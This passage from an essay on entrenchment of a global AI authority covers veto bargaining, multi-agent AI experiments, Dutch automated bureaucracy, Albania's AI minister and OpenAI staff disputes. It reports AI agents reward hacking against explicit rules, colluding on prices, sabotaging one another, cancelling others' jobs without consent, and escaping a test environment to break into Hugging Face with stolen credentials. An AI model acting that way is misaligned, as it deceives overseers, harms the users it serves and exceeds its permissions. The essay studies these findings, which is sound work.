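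In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) studied a three-member committee that repeatedly divides a fixed sum, with one member holding a veto. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. The proposal passes if the veto holder and at least one other member vote for it. Otherwise, the previous division stays in force.

In the earlier example, three blocs shared 90 units of computing power, and any division could be overturned because any two blocs could outvote the third. If bloc A has a veto, its share gradually grows instead. Suppose A holds 30 units, B holds 60 and C has none, and each bloc cares three-quarters as much about the next round as about this one.

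A will block any proposal that cuts its 30 units, so its share cannot fall. When A proposes, it needs one more vote, and C's is easier to win than B's because C has nothing. But C won't agree in exchange for a single unit. C might propose next and could then take everything A does not hold, so raising A's share reduces what C could take. In Nunnari's solution, C requires exactly half of what B holds. B holds 60 units, so A gives C 30, ends up with 60 itself and leaves B with none. The next time A proposes, B's vote is the easier one to win.

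| | A (veto) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| After A's first proposal | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| After its second | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| After its third | 82.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

If B or C proposes in between, it takes everything except A's share. In general, securing another member's vote requires *δ*/(3 − 2*δ*) times the richer member's share, where *δ* is the weight on the future. A higher *δ* slows the drift but does not stop it. With *δ* at one half, the share needed for a vote falls to a quarter of the richer member's, and A goes from 30 to 75 in one step.

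A may even accept a temporary loss. If each member starts with 30 units and *δ* is three-quarters, A would vote for a division that gave it only 15, provided that one of the others dropped to zero, because A could later win that member's vote with a small offer.

The result depends on A being able to make proposals. If only B and C could make them, A would just keep its original share. Very patient members can also protect each other in some versions of the model. When *δ* is above about 0.68, there are other solutions in which everyone keeps something indefinitely. Nunnari also discusses a related model in which the prize comes in indivisible pieces, and sufficiently patient members without a veto can keep equal shares. This exception may matter for an AI authority, because data centres are closer to indivisible pieces than dollars are.

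To test the theory, Nunnari recruited 96 undergraduates in San Diego and put them in committees of three, which divided 60 tokens (worth two dollars) each round. A die roll after each round determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was three in four in half the sessions, which gave players a reason to be patient, and one in two in the other half. The table shows the chance that each kind of division survived the next round.

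| Division in force | Patient committees | Impatient committees |
|---|---|---|
| Veto holder has at least two-thirds | 98% | 97% |
| Everyone has at least a quarter | 80% | 55% |
| The two others share nearly everything | 67% | 29% |

As the theory predicts, the veto holder's average share rose during the games, and it rose faster in the impatient committees. Once the veto holder had two-thirds of the money, the other members hardly ever got it back. The students departed from the theory mainly by leaving fair divisions in place. In the model, the next proposer breaks them up at once.

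That restraint might not last long enough to matter. If 80 per cent of fair divisions survive each round, only about 11 per cent survive ten rounds, while 82 per cent of the lopsided ones do. My calculation assumes these rates stay constant, but a norm of fairness might strengthen with time, and the patient games, which lasted four rounds on average, may have been too short to show it.

 

Three selfish strangers with no common aim thus produced a policy that moved in one direction and rarely reversed. This counts against the sceptic's third step, although the veto holder's will prevailed. But the students could not leave the room with their tokens. A government whose share of computing power was shrinking could withdraw or build its own data centres, and that threat might stop the drift early.

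In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) used a different default. Their committees divided a single sum, and every failed proposal destroyed part of it. The loss was 50 per cent in "urgent" committees and 5 per cent in the rest, according to Sung's *Dissertation abstract: Essays on veto bargaining games*. A veto holder who refused an offer therefore shrank the sum for everyone, including themselves.

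Committees with a veto holder took longer to decide than committees without one, and they reached less consensus. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise. The veto also made proposers considerably more powerful. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) analysed two ways to weaken veto holders: setting a deadline for the negotiations and adding members without vetoes. Nunnari's model points to a third way, letting states have a veto or the right to draft proposals, but not both.

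### Several veto holders

A global AI authority would probably have more than one veto holder. Nunnari extended the model, but not the experiment, to cover this case. In this version, only veto holders can make proposals, and each proposal needs votes from all of them and some of the other members. In the solution he describes, the veto holders take everything from the other members within three rounds. The division then stays fixed, because any change would leave at least one veto holder with less.

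Suppose three blocs with vetoes hold 20 units each and the smaller states share the other 30. If enough smaller states already have nothing, the proposing bloc can get their votes without giving them anything. It must still give units to the other two veto holders, because its gain will weaken them in later rounds. With *δ* at three-quarters, each of them demands 7.5 of the 30 units and the proposer keeps 15. The shares then stay at 35, 27.5 and 27.5.

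Competition between the veto holders affects how the blocs divide the gains and then locks in the result, but it does not save the smaller states. Requiring more votes from the smaller states delays this outcome but does not prevent it. Veto player theory takes the existing policy as given, so it leaves out the earlier stage in which the veto holders shape the policy they later protect.

### Copies of one model

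An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser, with little human direction. If every agent in an authority's administration ran on the same model, it might seem that they could hardly disagree. The argument that copies of a loyal AI could make an authority permanent relies on something like this assumption.

Copies of an AI agent tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents began work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at once.

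Members of a group can hinder cooperation by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out across the options.

 These 2026 experiments compared groups in which every agent saw the same arbitrary number with groups in which each saw a different one. With the model Sol, groups averaged 5.12 completed jobs when the numbers were the same and 7.25 when they differed. With Gemini the averages were 5.50 and 7.25. The numbers carried no useful information, but they gave the copies a reason to do different things. (A third model, Haiku, crowded onto one option regardless.)

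Agents can also collude against the people they are supposed to serve. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a private channel, they matched one another's prices. Rival governments that used AI agents to negotiate would have to consider that the agents might agree with each other more readily than the governments would like.

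### How cheating spreads

A staff of identical AI copies can also change its behavior without any change to the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely satisfied the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

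When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent did so in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

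An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the cheating first spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

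These agents were not a faction in the sense used here. They had no aim that set them apart from their colleagues, and they showed no loyalty to the cheater. Many wrote in their reasoning that, judging by the record, the approach seemed acceptable. They were more like workers in an office where everyone pads their expenses because the last padded claim was approved.

Even so, the results bear on permanence. A majority vote among copies, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested as a safeguard against drift, would help little if the copies had all read the same record and 94 per cent of them had learned the same bad habit from it. Their other suggestion, restarting from a tested state, does better here. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent did,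 compared with 32 per cent of agents with no such history. (A staff that cheats 32 per cent of the time is still a bad staff.)

Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted. It is not known how often an AI inspectorate would start cheating by itself.

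### When nobody owns the problem

AI agents have no budgets or careers to defend, but dividing work among them can still make them neglect the overall task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars a patient on average. It could not meet both targets, because even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of the 100 test patients at 4,000 dollars each and discharge the others at 500 dollars each, an average of 1,445 dollars a patient. The agents had to decide whether to exceed the budget or miss more cases than the target allowed.

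Teams missed many more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An authority could not have predicted either result by testing one agent.

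Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would leave sick patients untreated, or try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences account for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. The explanation fits the news task less well.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety across the whole project, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This is a sensible way to run a software team, but in a global AI authority it would also create one very powerful post. The experiments used only Claude models, and the agents on each team shared a goal, whereas the agents of rival governments would not.

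### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines agents that serve different people. In 77 scenarios, several users wanted shares of something too scarce to satisfy them all. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models.

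| Shared resource and measure | Model | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing software (same measure) | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments, when details arrived piecemeal (share of cases handled successfully) | Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
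| | Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

On the computing budget, agents that could not message each other did even worse, at 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5. Larger teams also had more idle members. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one user had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The team member that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message arrived after it had committed to the order.

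These failures were avoidable. When Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent at the clinic the same strict booking procedure, success with Opus 5 rose from about 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent without those instructions. Separate agents can evidently work well together if their users agree on a procedure, but for rival blocs, reaching that agreement is the main difficulty.

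To test how AI agents handle incompatible instructions, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

Outcomes varied by model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy shutting the others out or did not end. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders and asked a human to step in. A deadlocked council might have no human whom all its blocs would accept in that role.

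This is probably the most useful of the AI experiments for the argument from factions. The three copies were identical, so their conflict came entirely from their instructions. Likewise, buying all of an authority's AI from one developer would not unite its staff if each bloc could instruct its own share of the agents. A single chain of command would remove that source of conflict among the agents, but the blocs would still fight over who controlled it.

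### Models from rival countries

Member states might instead insist on models built in their own countries. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures in the UN's six official languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. This method avoids asking models directly for their opinions, because their answers to such questions tend to change with the wording.

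The largest differences between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese were mostly predictable. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed, the American ones over progressive values and the Chinese ones according to whether their makers focused on domestic or international users.

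Part of the gap comes from the language of the question. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers about Russia and Ukraine leaned further towards Russia in the official languages of countries that gave Ukraine less support in UN votes. Two delegates could therefore get different briefings from the same model if one wrote in Arabic and the other in French.

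On some national disputes, a model's answers seem to depend heavily on which country it was made in. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and every Chinese model failed by the benchmark's standard. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), the American models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave policies lower scores when China or Russia endorsed them than when the United States or the European Union did. If a secretariat used such a model to assess member states' proposals, China would have a fair reason to complain.

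Other results make national AI blocs look less solid. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese made only a slight difference. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how 24 models responded to requests that would shift power between countries. The models protected American targets least, and the bias was in the same direction for models from American and Chinese developers.

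The findings are easier to reconcile if national differences come mainly from deliberate shaping late in training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, when developers use examples and human feedback to adjust a model's behaviour. Even then, models from four Chinese developers differed. Qwen was strongly anti-Western, Yi favoured China only against the United States, Baichuan favoured China only against some developing countries, and GLM was mildly biased against China.

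So a government that wanted its AI agents to represent its bloc faithfully could not rely on their having been built at home. It would have to train or instruct them to do so, and nothing in these studies suggests that this would be hard on a subject like Taiwan. National blocs could then persist through AI delegates that never retire or develop loyalties to other blocs. However, all of this evidence comes from models' answers to questions, and a model that describes a dissident coldly might still negotiate a reasonable deal on inspections.

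The team experiments mostly used copies of one model on each team, so they may understate the friction in a staff drawn from rival developers. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget scenarios, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. If one bloc's agents took computing time without asking and another bloc's agents always asked first, the second bloc would have good reason to change its model.

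## Automated administration and staff dissent in practice

Governments began handing routine decisions to software in the 1960s, long before anyone could experiment on teams of AI agents. No existing institution has AI doing most of its work, so these cases can show where factions move when software takes over some of the work, but not whether factions would vanish if it took over nearly all of it.

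### How discretion moved to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in two Dutch agencies. One gave grants to students who could not afford higher education. Its officials knew most of the applicants and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on. They also had great freedom to set the amounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

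The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Each step the computers took over required the previous steps to follow a standard form, so the officials lost a little freedom every time. By the early 1980s, the officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. A person now judged an application only if the student objected. Students later began to enter their own data, so the agency needed fewer clerks too.

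The second case was traffic fines. Until 1990, a speeding driver might encounter a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, each of whom could be lenient. The new system used cameras, fixed fines and a central collection agency, which at first left its telephone number off the penalty notices. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

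In both agencies, discretion moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turned the law into software. They had to define vague terms and decide which databases to link. For example, they coded the rules on students' travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected. A mistaken definition in the software affected everyone it covered, so it could harm more people than a prejudiced official who handled only his own applicants.

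Bovens and Zouridis think a large agency automates this far only if a dominant coalition of legal experts and system designers wants it to and has the backing of managers who care about efficiency. On this account, automation was partly a victory of one bureaucratic faction over another. Politicians approved the money and the legal changes but never openly debated whether the change was desirable.

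The winning faction was small, and its power came from knowing things that others did not. The sociologist Michel Crozier described this kind of power in French state tobacco factories in the 1960s. Rules governed almost everything there except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they avoided writing down their methods, so even the managers depended on them. In an AI-run administration, the few people who could explain why a model had refused a licence might hold similar power.

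The Dutch software followed rules people had written in advance. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to agencies that process thousands of similar cases. They thought laws with an "if this, then that" structure were much easier to automate than laws that require an official to weigh competing interests. Deciding whether an AI project is too dangerous to license would often require weighing such interests. Current AI models can make these judgments, but their designers may not know beforehand how a model will treat an unusual case. The designers' choices still have large effects. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in a team's instructions made cheating much more common.

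### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Zouridis and Bovens (2020) extended the theory to organisations that use data science to decide how to use their resources and where to intervene. The Dutch tax administration had been doing this with childcare benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), from 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being wrong. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the model's output did not include reasons for the scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

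The officials still made the final decisions, and the model was only part of what went wrong. The administration treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small errors, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax administration, wrote a memo in March 2017 arguing that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The memo came to light in October 2020, and she gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that autumn. The inquiry's report was damning, and the government resigned in January 2021. Palmen could not change the policy from inside the administration, but her evidence to the inquiry helped to discredit it.

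### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. He assigned it to oversee all public procurement and promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The newspaper Koha quotes him explaining that it is hard to be fair in "a country of cousins". He hoped to free procurement from personal factions by taking people out of the process.

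Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, as saying that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026 and that he knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The following month Rama promoted it at the UN General Assembly as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). Diella therefore appears not to have decided any tenders in its first year as minister for procurement.

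Diella has no relatives to favor, but the people who can change its instructions work for Prime Minister Edi Rama. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella with Microsoft, reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker, a reporter for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. The presidential decree that appointed Rama's government also made him responsible for Diella. After Diella made its debut as a minister, the broadcaster DW reported that the government had given no details of its code, its training data or the people supervising it. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, because a minister must be a person who answers to citizens.

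In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). A court put both officials under house arrest. The prosecutors investigated 19 of the agency's procurements, worth up to about 59 million euros in total. They allege that senior officials helped a criminal group choose the winners in advance, and that competitors faced threats and violence, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They also suspect that the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw his appeals against tenders.

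These allegations remain unproven. By mid-August the prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. The High Court later released the director from house arrest but required her to report to the police twice a month, and on 3 November she was still under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and nobody has shown that anyone tampered with Diella.

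The alleged methods would also have defeated a much better system. If a gang frightens three of four companies out of bidding for a contract, even perfectly fair software will award it to the gang's company, the only bidder left. An official could get the same result by writing a specification that only one company can meet. A global AI authority would have a similar weakness if national officials chose which data centres to declare, even if its AI inspectors were incorruptible.

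The affair can also be read more favourably. In a *New York Times* report translated by Alfapress, Dr Hoxhaj, an expert, says the government did not interfere with the investigation into the agency. If so, human prosecutors with some independence have so far done more against corruption in Albanian procurement than the AI minister has. Parliament could, in principle, create such prosecutors for an automated agency too.

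### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees have while an institution needs them. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had taken part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left.

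The OpenAI employees' threat to quit worked because their skills made up most of the company's value and Microsoft was ready to hire them. They also had money at stake, since the crisis had put in doubt a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars.

In this case the staff used their power to rescue Altman from a board whose charter put it above him. His supporters resembled a personal faction that included nine-tenths of the workforce. If AI systems had been doing the work, the result would have depended on whose instructions took priority. The board might have been able to enforce its decision, or Altman might have been able to ignore the board without help from employees.

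### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

Safety staff left both OpenAI and Anthropic amid public disputes in September and October 2026. The best-documented dispute began with a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, became METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

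OpenAI said the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broke the trust its work requires, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, but did not specify what the researchers had done.

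The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they followed the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a press leak. They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and whether the rules allowed it.

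The letter also mentions a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed. So many employees shared a concern, but a petition does not stop work. OpenAI could manage without three researchers in 2026, but it could not have managed without 700 employees in 2023. A single resignation does not stop work either. Unless many colleagues follow, its main effect comes from what the person says publicly afterwards, and the institution loses someone who might have objected to the next decision.

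### Which levers survive automation

The people in these cases put pressure on institutions in several ways, and AI staff would not weaken all of them equally.

| What people did | Case | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Used their own judgment on each applicant | Dutch student grants | The agency needed officials to handle cases |
| Threatened to leave together | OpenAI, 2023 | The company needed their work, and Microsoft would hire them |
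| Published their objections | OpenAI, 2026 | They had inside knowledge and an audience |
| Gave evidence to parliament | Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament could question officials and bring down the government |
| Sued | Albania's AI minister | A court had power over the government |

The first two would lose most of their force in an AI-run administration, as the theories of ruling coalitions predict. The others could still work against an institution that did not need anyone's labour. The clearest example is the lawsuit brought by Anila Bisha, an actor who says she licensed her face and voice for the e-Albania chatbot but never agreed to become a minister. She asked a court to stop the government using them and award her a million euros. The government says her claim has no basis. She could bring the case even though the Albanian cabinet did not depend on her.

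Korbak knew about the Hugging Face investigation because OpenAI had given him a job in it, and Palmen knew about the parents because the tax administration employed lawyers. An authority that gave such work to AI systems would have fewer people able to reveal what it had done. Records might partly make up for this, and the Albanian government says Diella's decisions will be auditable. But records help only if outsiders can demand and understand them.

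Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies publish the decision trees in their software, that parliaments review them, and that citizens be able to ask for a person to consider unusual circumstances. Publication would achieve less with a modern AI model, because nobody can read its billions of numbers as a set of rules. The right to a human review could still work if the reviewer had the power to overrule the system.

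Publicity and law would also do less to restrain an international body. The Dutch government had to answer to a parliament and was about to face an election, while an entrenched authority would face neither. The UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts. In 2016 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case brought on behalf of Haitians who blamed UN peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic that killed thousands. The founders of an AI authority could grant it less immunity and set up a court with the power to change its AI systems' instructions. They would then have to ensure that no single government could block the appointment of judges, as the United States did at the WTO.
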